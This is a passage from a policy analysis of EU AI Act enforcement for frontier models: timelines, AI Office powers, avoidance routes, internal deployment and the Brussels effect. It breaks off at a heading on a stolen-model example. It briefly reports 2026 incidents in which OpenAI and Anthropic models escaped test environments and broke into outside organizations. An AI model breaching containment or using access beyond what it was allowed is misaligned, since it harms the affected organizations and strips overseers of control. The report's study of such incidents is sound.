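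Preemption would also stop incident reports from going to state officials, while the AI Office and European national authorities would continue to receive them. The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement, but does not require it to. The reports might also arrive later, because the Code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

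The EU has no full equivalent of Illinois's annual audit. The Code requires signatories to check internally whether their risk management works, and to bring in outsiders for this "as appropriate". A company that considered its internal checks sufficient could argue that it needed no outside auditor.

American whistleblowers would lose the most. An EU directive protects people who report violations of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to violations of the Act. But that protection takes effect through member states' national laws, which an engineer employed in San Francisco under an American contract would have little prospect of using. The Code is broad enough to cover that engineer, since it describes a healthy company as one that does not retaliate against "any person" who reports systemic risks to the authorities, but it gives the engineer no right to sue. If the company fired the engineer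 for reporting, the AI Office could treat the dismissal as a sign of a poor risk culture, but that would not get the engineer's job back.

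## When the EU can enforce its rules, and what it has done so far

The EU's safety duties for frontier models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them until August 2, 2026. By December 6, 2026, it had questioned more than 30 companies and announced no fines. The complaint that the EU's rules are late is therefore out of date for frontier models, but it is harder to tell whether critics are right that the Commission won't enforce them.

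### The timetable

The dates in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* depend on when a company first placed its model on the EU market:

- August 2, 2025: the duties start to apply to new general-purpose models.
- August 2, 2026: the Commission can enforce the duties for those models.
- August 2, 2027: the Commission can also enforce them for models that were on the market before August 2025.

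During the first year, a developer that ignored the duties broke EU law, but the Commission could not fine it. If Congress had passed the moratorium in July 2025, then for the next 13 months no American or European regulator could have enforced a safety rule written for frontier models. A preemption bill passed now would not leave that gap.

The 2027 date applies only to older models, which limits its importance. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cutoff, and its competitors have released new flagship models since then. But the Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same company as part of the original model's life, so a developer that kept improving a base model from early 2025 could claim another eight months. It could not make that claim for a new base model trained from scratch.

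### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU postponed an important part of the AI Act, but not the frontier rules. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the Commission's new powers began.

The confusion arises because two things were due to start on August 2, 2026: the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The Omnibus postponed only the rules for high-risk systems.

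The final text published by the Council of the EU delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It delays the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

The Omnibus does not amend the articles on the duties for frontier models, the Commission's powers over those models, or the fines. It also keeps the 2027 deadline for older models.

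The Omnibus made one change to the rules on the Code of Practice by removing the Commission's power to give the Code "general validity" through a formal act, on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. This is a small gain for Meta, which refused to sign the Code, because the Commission can no longer raise the Code's legal status this way.

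The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over products. With some exceptions, the office alone now oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. In these cases it can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

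These powers cover the product but not the underlying model, so an inquiry into how a developer handles systemic risk still depends on what the developer hands over. Even when investigating a product, the AI Office can search a company's office in Dublin but not its laboratory in San Francisco.

### From a question to a fine

For general-purpose models, the AI Act gives the Commission five main powers, which it exercises through the AI Office.

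1. Request information. The Commission can demand documents and answers by a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information the office can't tell whether a company is meeting its duties.
2. Evaluate the model. The Commission can test a model itself if the company's answers are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts issues an alert about systemic risk.
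3. Require measures. The Commission can tell a company to correct its documentation or appoint a representative. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, it must first carry out an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern.
4. Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its safety duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) therefore advises developers to set up internal procedures for checking their answers before any request from the AI Office arrives.

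The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure during an evaluation, with any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, which the company could otherwise use to prepare its next model for the tests.

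### Where the time goes

That regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It gives companies several protections that slow the Commission down.

Before an evaluation, the Commission consults a board of member state representatives and issues a decision that specifies the access it needs. If it wants outside experts to run the tests, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for frontier developers. The Commission can save time by appointing members of its Scientific Panel directly.

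A fine takes longer because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest of the file. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

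The Commission can request information or evaluate a model without first opening proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding that a company has broken the Act.

This power is the closest European equivalent to the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June, and it may also be the easiest to challenge. The Commission's own procedural regulation provides for interim measures, but the Act's list of powers over models does not mention them. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not given it.

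### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers came from two incidents that became public in July 2026. One was the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

Foo reported for Reuters on July 31 that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission could not yet compel the companies to answer, because its power to do so began two days later.

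The Commission first used those powers before the end of August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed this on September 1 without naming the companies. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The article described the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation.

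dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent its formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel that the Commission had asked in its first requests, among other things, whether companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't escape. In a speech in Dublin on October 14, she also mentioned outside evaluation and monitoring how people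 use models.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the cases as the first test of whether the Commission could enforce the Act. The move from voluntary documents to formal requests exposed both companies to fines for misleading answers. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the models itself.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and said the decision could slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

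As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had asked questions and received answers but had not announced a formal investigation. Opening one would not mean it had found a violation. Under its procedural rules, it must close a case if it finds no grounds for a fine.

The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for anything they did before August 2, 2026, because EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The duties on new models already applied when the incidents happened, but the Commission did not yet have the power to fine. It would have a stronger case if it found that poor containment had continued after that date, or that a company had given misleading answers to its questions.

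The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU. The answer could matter because the Act's duty to reduce risk covers systemic risks "at Union level". A break-in at a single American company might not qualify, although the Commission could argue that an escaped model could have ended up anywhere. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers models still being tested.

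### American pressure

The Trump administration has regularly accused the EU of using its digital laws to target Google, Apple and Meta, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on first revision of Digital Markets Act*. The Commission answers that its rules apply regardless of a company's nationality. Almost every company that the frontier rules were written for is American, so this argument is likely to recur whenever the AI Office acts.

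Recent cases suggest that pressure can affect the timing of the Commission's decisions, and perhaps the size of its fines, without stopping them. In September 2025 the Commission delayed an antitrust fine on Google for a few days after the EU's trade commissioner objected, then fined the company €2.95 billion. President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In April 2025 the Commission had fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. The fine was well under 1 percent of Apple's annual revenue, although the law allows up to 10 percent. A company might reasonably expect a fine under the AI Act to be far below that law's 3 percent limit.

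In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States. The Commission still opened another investigation of X in January 2026, after sexually explicit images made with the company's Grok tool spread on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

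These cases are better evidence of the Commission's willingness to act than anything it has done so far under the AI Act. The Commission has fined American companies several times while Washington threatened retaliation, which is much riskier for a regulator than sending questionnaires.

The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries are also unusually easy to defend in Washington. The White House told AI companies in October to report and fix incidents of this kind, so objecting to the Commission's questions would look inconsistent. A case over Meta's refusal to publish a safety framework, or an order to withdraw a flagship American model, would test the Commission's resolve much more.

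Preemption might make those harder cases even more difficult. As long as California requires safety frameworks, the Commission can say it asks American companies for much the same thing as their home state does. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, a European fine over a safety framework would openly conflict with American policy. But some European officials might feel more responsible for frontier models if no American regulator were watching them.

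### A small office with a growing workload

The AI Office had 140 staff in spring 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen gave the figures after Anthropic announced Mythos, when asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models.

Forty people is a small team to examine the work of companies that employ thousands, and they can't all work on the same case. But with only roughly five frontier developers to supervise, the AI Office could assign several people to each. It would struggle more if it had to analyze detailed replies from 30 companies while also evaluating a model and defending a fine in court.

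The Omnibus has added to the office's workload by making it responsible for chatbots and other products. It also requires that the office receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

The AI Office has outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with model providers to report violations, and another for businesses that build on the models. A tip from an engineer in San Francisco could help the office decide which documents to request.

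### How long earlier cases took

The Commission has enforced the EU's other digital laws slowly, with most of the delay coming after it opens a case. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023, about four months after the duties began for the largest platforms, and fined X two years later. Under the Digital Markets Act, it opened cases against Apple, Google and Meta within weeks of the duties taking effect in March 2024, and fined Apple and Meta 13 months later.

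If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved about as quickly as it did against X. At the pace of the earlier cases, any fine would come between early 2028 and early 2029, by which time the models that broke out in 2026 would be obsolete.

The Commission has sole responsibility for frontier models, so a company can't choose a friendlier regulator by moving its office to another member state. National authorities enforce the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and many of the biggest cases fell to Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters. People who expect weak enforcement sometimes cite the privacy law, whose largest cases also took years, but this difference makes the comparison less useful.

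Slow fines are a bigger weakness in regulating AI than in regulating social media or app stores, because a developer may release several generations of models during one investigation. The Commission would have to use its faster powers to affect a dangerous model in time. Of these, it has publicly used only the power to ask questions.

### What companies do before anyone is fined

An enforcement power can change companies' behavior before a regulator uses it. A developer that thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion fine has reason to spend up to $100 million to avoid it, and good documentation costs far less than that. Refusing to cooperate could also damage a company's relations with the AI Office for years.

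Most of the main American developers have signed the Code's safety chapter, but their cooperation doesn't show that the Commission would punish a company that refused to comply with the Act. Developers may comply because they expect enforcement, because California already requires similar work, because business customers ask for it, or because they would have done it anyway.

Preemption would remove one of those other reasons. If companies follow the EU's rules partly because state laws already require much of the same work, some might do less in Europe after Congress preempted those laws. Their compliance would then depend more on whether they expected the Commission to act.

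There would be better evidence if a developer withheld documents or refused to let the AI Office test a model, because the Commission would then have to decide whether to fine the developer and risk American retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's questions, so it has not yet had to make that choice with either.

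## Whether developers can avoid the EU rules or confine them to Europe

A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules without defying the Commission. It can keep a model out of Europe, sell Europeans a different version, use the model only inside the company, claim one of the AI Act's research exclusions, or argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If developers lose little by taking these options, it matters little that EU law formally binds American developers (premise 4). Developers that do comply might still do so only in Europe and change nothing for Americans, which would make premise 5 false.

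*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues lawful ways around the EU AI Act but found little documented use of them so far. It uses examples from other fields instead, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. There is better evidence on withheld models, because product delays are publicly visible.

### Models that arrived late or never

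GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26 percent of its releases.

Europeans rarely had to wait for the world's most capable model. The exception was Claude 3 Opus in 2024, which reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late, though European software developers could use it through the API at the same time as Americans.

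GovAI tentatively blames regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found in the EU and UK. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially for training on personal data, and products that handled images, audio or video seemed to face more trouble than text products. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays.

The best-known cases fit this pattern. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns, according to CEPA. In June 2024 Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant after the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in any of these cases.

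Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies mention the AI Act, along with the Digital Markets Act and data protection rules, when they explain late launches. These explanations are weak evidence, because a company benefits from blaming a law it wants to change. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspected companies of slowing launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent.

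Delays are more common in the EU than in the UK, which has much the same data protection law but no AI Act. The Act could in principle explain the difference, but GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement of data protection law in the EU and slower guidance on how that law applies to language models. This seems right for most of the period, since the Act's duties for frontier models applied only in the last ten months.

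In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU. The frontier duties applied throughout those months, so they evidently did not drive the companies away. But the Commission could not enforce them until August, so the data cannot show how a company would react to a serious threat of a fine.

In June 2026, US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Virkkunen replied that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) described another wait for access. Anthropic was offering its strongest models only to selected partners, so such a wait is weak evidence of whether the AI Act deters companies.

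If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, a model withheld from the EU and sold only in the United States could escape both the state frontier laws and the EU's duties. The usual argument overlooks that Americans could then be using a model nobody regulates, even with the EU as the only binding regulator of frontier models in general.

### Whether leaving would pay

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. A threat to leave is credible only if the company would lose more by staying than by leaving.

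Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has worldwide turnover of $50 billion and a profit margin of 30 percent, and spends $50 million a year complying with the EU's rules. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so the developer could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

| Share of sales in the EU | EU profit before these costs | Left after compliance | Left after compliance and a maximum fine |
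|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $2.25 billion | $2.20 billion | $0.70 billion |
| 5% | $0.75 billion | $0.70 billion | −$0.80 billion |

With 15 percent of its sales in the EU, the developer earns 2.25 − 0.05 − 1.5 = $0.70 billion by staying, even in a year when it pays the maximum fine. With 5 percent, it earns $0.70 billion in a year without a fine but loses money in a year with the maximum fine, so staying is profitable on average only if the yearly chance of a maximum fine is below 0.70 ÷ 1.5, or about 47 percent.

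A chance that high would be far greater than the Commission's enforcement of its other digital laws suggests. The invented compliance cost is also probably too high. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance. A frontier model would cost more, but $50 million is more than a hundred times the top estimate.

The calculation may understate the case for staying. Leaving Europe would not recover money already spent on training, so the relevant margin is what European customers pay minus the cost of serving them. A developer that loses money overall can still make money from those customers. Leaving also would not cancel a fine for violations already committed.

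The result is different for a company that earns most of its money from products other than AI. If the Commission counted the whole corporate group's turnover, an advertising company with $400 billion in revenue could face a fine of $12 billion over a model that earned very little in Europe. The company could withdraw the model and keep selling advertisements there. Google and Meta therefore have more to gain from withholding a model from Europe than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little besides AI.

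The calculation would also change if the Commission demanded something more expensive than tests and documents. A safeguard that made the model much less useful, or a delay of several months while competitors sold newer models, could cost the developer more than any fine.

### Selling Europeans a different version

Meta withheld only part of Llama 3.2 from the EU when it released the models in September 2024. The license barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could process images, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on them. The text-only versions were available to everyone.

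The Commission's guidelines accept a license that excludes the European market if the exclusion is clear and unequivocal. If another company still puts a product built on the model on that market, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. But the license cannot stop Europeans from downloading the weights, so it mainly deters businesses that worry about lawsuits.

It is easier to exclude users in the EU from a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Unlike the June export order, which depended on users' nationality, the AI Act applies to models offered on the EU market, so a developer could mostly rely on users' locations and billing addresses.

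A developer can also give different customers different safeguards without training a second model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer could likewise run stricter filters for Europeans than for Americans.

Developers could also change the model itself, but training two separate frontier models would cost far more than maintaining two filters. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe "early forking", in which a developer changes a basic feature early in development and then maintains two sets of technology in parallel. Gmeiner (2026), in the master's thesis *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, points out that the obstacle is expense, not technical impossibility.

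Adding filters for Europeans does not remove a developer's duties under the EU rules, because those duties apply to the underlying model. To avoid them, the developer would have to sell Europeans an older or smaller model that fell below the threshold, and a competitor might offer them a better one.

### Models that never leave the company

Of the ways to avoid the EU rules, keeping a model in-house is the hardest for the EU to block. The developer gives up the revenue from selling the model, but a model that speeds up the company's own research may be worth more if it is kept than if it is sold.

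It could also leave some of the most dangerous models without effective rules. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, starts from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš warns companies not to assume that the AI Act doesn't cover what they keep in-house.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The question arises because the Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. Article 2(1) covers systems that a company puts into service in the EU, including for its own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Read literally,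 it leaves out a model that nobody outside the company can use.

Recital 97 supports a broader reading. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo argues that this would cover most internal use, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can write code or run experiments for its developer.

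The same recital has an exception for purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A developer could try to rely on this exception, but a model that helps build its next commercial product seems fairly essential to providing that product.

The developer has a better defense if it uses the model only outside the EU. The Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU, and a company can restrict a model to its staff in San Francisco. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if employees in the EU used the system's output, such as the results of automated research. The company could avoid this by not sharing the results with its European offices, which would be inconvenient but far less damaging than giving up European customers.

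### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that also powers a chatbot has more than one purpose, so the exclusion would not cover a company's main commercial models. It is less clear whether it would cover a model built only to do AI research.

The Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can run at full production scale. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would count as scientific research, and a system that finds ways to use chips more efficiently in training would count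 as product research.

This reading would deny the exclusion to most of the internal work that worries safety experts, but a court might not adopt it. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. Scientific research under the EU's privacy law is also a broad category that includes privately funded work and technological development. A developer could reasonably argue that automated AI research qualifies.

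Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, so the exclusion is temporary for any model that eventually goes on sale in Europe. Pistillo reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026. If putting a system into service includes internal use, the exclusion would end even earlier, when employees started relying on the system for ordinary work.

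OpenAI could invoke the testing exclusion in Article 2(8) over the Hugging Face break-in, since the model was supposed to be in a testing environment. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI could reply that the model's escape did not turn the test into real-world testing, because the model was never meant to operate in the real world. If the Court of Justice accepted that argument, the exclusion would cover the containment failures that the Commission has been asking about.

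The Code of Practice narrows the gap by requiring signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. But Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the EU requires detailed assessments of a model's abilities only when a company releases it. A company that uses a model only internally needs just high-level policy documents, and it decides for itself when the model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

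California's and New York's laws both explicitly address developers' internal use of models. Kwon and Casper criticize these laws for leaving key terms undefined and giving regulators no independent way to check what companies report. But a developer subject to them cannot simply claim that they don't apply to models it hasn't released. Preemption would remove these laws, which are the clearest American rules on internal models. The EU's rules would remain, but whether they cover internal models is especially doubtful.

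### Disputing the classification

A developer that crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations can argue that its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk, as WilmerHale (2025) explains. This costs little beyond legal fees, but it is unlikely to work for a flagship model, because the argument would contradict the company's own marketing of the model as the best in the world.

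A subtler approach would be to stay below the threshold. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason longer before it answers. That computation may not count toward the threshold, which covers only training. However, the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its benchmark results and its reach in the EU market, so a smaller model that matched the leading ones would be an obvious candidate.

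### Bradford's five conditions

Most developers will probably keep selling their main models in Europe and accept the duties EU law imposes. Premise 5 then depends on whether they change how they treat Americans. Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect gives five conditions under which companies apply EU rules everywhere without any other government asking them to.

1. Market size. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them able to pay for AI services. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up a lot by leaving. Meta would give up less by withholding a model that it lets people download for free.
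2. Regulatory capacity. The regulator must be able to write detailed rules and punish companies that break them. The Commission has strong legal powers over frontier models, but a small safety staff and no fines under the AI Act so far.
3. Strict rules. A company that already meets a tougher standard elsewhere has nothing to change. The EU's duties are mostly stricter than the state laws, with exceptions for public disclosure, outside audits and internal models. Preemption would widen the difference.
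4. Inelastic targets. The thing that the EU regulates must not be able to move away. A developer can train in Texas or Norway, but European customers remain in Europe, and the duties attach to selling to them. Internal models fail this condition, because a company can use them wherever it likes.
5. Non-divisibility. Running one version for the whole world must be cheaper than running two. This is true of training a frontier model but not of everything the EU requires.

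The fourth condition is easy to confuse with a similar term in Siegmann and Anderljung, who use it to ask whether customers would keep buying if compliance made a product more expensive or less useful. Customers would probably keep buying frontier models if some extra testing raised the price, but a filter that refused many harmless requests could drive them to a competitor.

The fifth condition will largely determine how much the EU rules change what developers do in America. For example, when the EU required a common charging port on phones, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide because making two kinds of hardware would have been wasteful. But when the Digital Markets Act, another EU law, required Apple to allow rival app stores, it allowed them in the EU and kept its old rules in the United States, because it only had to change some software settings.

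### Which duties can stay in Europe

Frontier models have parts of both kinds. The table sorts the EU's main duties by whether a developer that sells the same model in the US and Europe could confine them to Europe.

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Testing the model and assessing its risks | No, one assessment covers the model everywhere |
| Safety training built into the model | Not without a second model |
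| Security for the weights | Hardly, since a thief needs only the least protected copy |
| Respecting copyright holders' refusals in training data | Not without a second training run |
| Filters and monitoring of users | Yes, fairly cheaply |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes |
| Notices to users | Yes |
| Release dates | Yes |

The first four rows are the best support for premise 5, because Americans share in whatever testing, training and security the EU requires.

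It is less certain that developers could limit stricter filters to Europe. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests along with the dangerous ones, so a developer might want to use a looser filter for its American customers. The AI Office could object that an attacker in Ohio could use the loosely filtered model to shut down a hospital in Munich, which would make the American version a risk to the EU too. That is a sensible reading of a duty to reduce systemic risks at Union level, but no court has tested it.

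Reporting duties are the easiest to confine to Europe, because American regulators don't receive what a company files with the EU. A company can also show a warning notice only to users in Europe.

Release dates affect safety as well as convenience. A developer could launch in the United States first and finish its European paperwork while Americans were already using the model. Americans would benefit from any testing the company had finished by then, but they would have no assurance that the AI Office had received the results.

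### The 2022 forecast and what has happened since

Siegmann and Anderljung published the most detailed early forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT and two years before the AI Act became law. They tentatively predicted that parts of the Act would spread beyond the EU, both because companies would choose to follow them elsewhere and because other governments would copy them. They thought the first was especially likely for large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers.

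They were more cautious about the general-purpose models that now dominate the debate, which they said "may also" experience the effect. They correctly anticipated that legislators might add special rules for these models, which the draft Act lacked. They also noted that developers might build EU requirements into a model so that customers could use it in compliant products, which would be a reason to comply globally regardless of fines.

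The paper's main forecast remains untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The paper also considered it unlikely that the United States would adopt stricter legislation than the EU, but that judgment looks less safe now. The GW Regulatory Studies Center judged the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act more onerous than the EU regime in one respect, because it required an independent assessment where the EU often lets a manufacturer declare its own compliance. If Congress passed a similar requirement, American rules could start to influence Europe.

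Other governments have mostly not copied the AI Act. CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled. Peru had passed laws that resemble the Act, and Norway was incorporating it into domestic law. Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore and others had chosen lighter approaches. The study's possible explanations include the Act's complexity and its high initial costs for companies.

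This is evidence against the Brussels effect as a theory of how legislation spreads, but it is much weaker evidence about how companies will behave. Japan's decision not to copy the Act has no effect on whether OpenAI trains one model or two. CEPA acknowledged that if a few large companies found it cheaper to build one version to EU specifications, their business customers would inherit the requirements.

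Some scholars doubt that the theory fits AI. Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect relies passively on the size of the European market, while the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls. Many countries also want their own models trained on their own languages. Mok has a point about world politics, but most frontier models still come from a few American companies with customers in Europe.

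Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, instead expects regulators to watch one another and borrow selectively, because the Act's provisions are so open-ended and AI is so uncertain. Another of Crum's reasons is that the AI market may be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms, which is hard to reconcile with there being only about five frontier developers. The prediction has still held up well. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have ended up with similar rules, and none simply copied another.

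The EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, is a mixed precedent for the Brussels effect, though supporters usually cite it. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which put them out of the law's reach. Both companies sold global products, so selling a global product does not alone guarantee that a company will follow EU rules worldwide.

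American courts would probably not stop a company that followed Microsoft's example. Gmeiner argues that some of the AI Act's obligations would conflict with the First Amendment if Congress enacted them, but that a private company's decision to follow them in the United States involves no government action for a court to review. Opponents of European influence would have to return to Congress for legislation.

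### Evidence that American practice has changed

The most visible new documents the AI Act has produced are summaries of training data. On the day enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that many summaries had obvious gaps. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, without naming the version, so readers could not tell which pages went into the model.

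Americans can read these summaries, so in that sense the EU has changed what they know. But since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has also required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, so a company may not have written such a document only to comply with the EU rules.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers still use the vocabulary of the EU's privacy law in their policies around the world. But the AI Act had left "only faint traces", and only Mistral, a French company, mentioned it explicitly. This counts only slightly against premise 5, because companies would not normally describe tests for biological weapons in a privacy policy, and the Act's frontier duties were only a few months old at the time.

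Safety practices would be better evidence, but most are older than the EU's rules. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. That same month, leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to write such frameworks. The EU's Code came more than a year later. CSIS found that the Seoul commitments have the same main elements as the Code and the state laws. A company that follows all three cannot easily tell which one made it act, and outsiders are even less able to.

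The dates make the problem worse. The EU's frontier duties had been in force for only five months when California's SB 53 took effect, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in the second of those months, so companies were already preparing for it.

Researchers could look instead at requirements that only the EU imposes, such as the Code's outside testing before launch. If a company began doing more outside testing on models it released first in America, that would suggest European influence. Even this evidence would be imperfect, because several developers already had voluntary testing agreements with CAISI.

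Preemption would provide a clearer test. If developers then shorten their published safety frameworks to the summaries that the Code requires, state law was probably the reason for the longer versions. If they also weaken their testing, the EU influences American practice less than premise 5 assumes.

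## A worked example: one stolen model under four sets of law

When a model's weights are stolen, small differences in legal wording determine which regulators the developer must tell. Under a moratorium, the EU would be the only regulator it had to tell if it sold the model in Europe. If it used the model only internally, it would probably not have to tell any AI regulator. The same is true under the law in force in December 2026, because California requires a report only after someone gets hurt.

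### The theft

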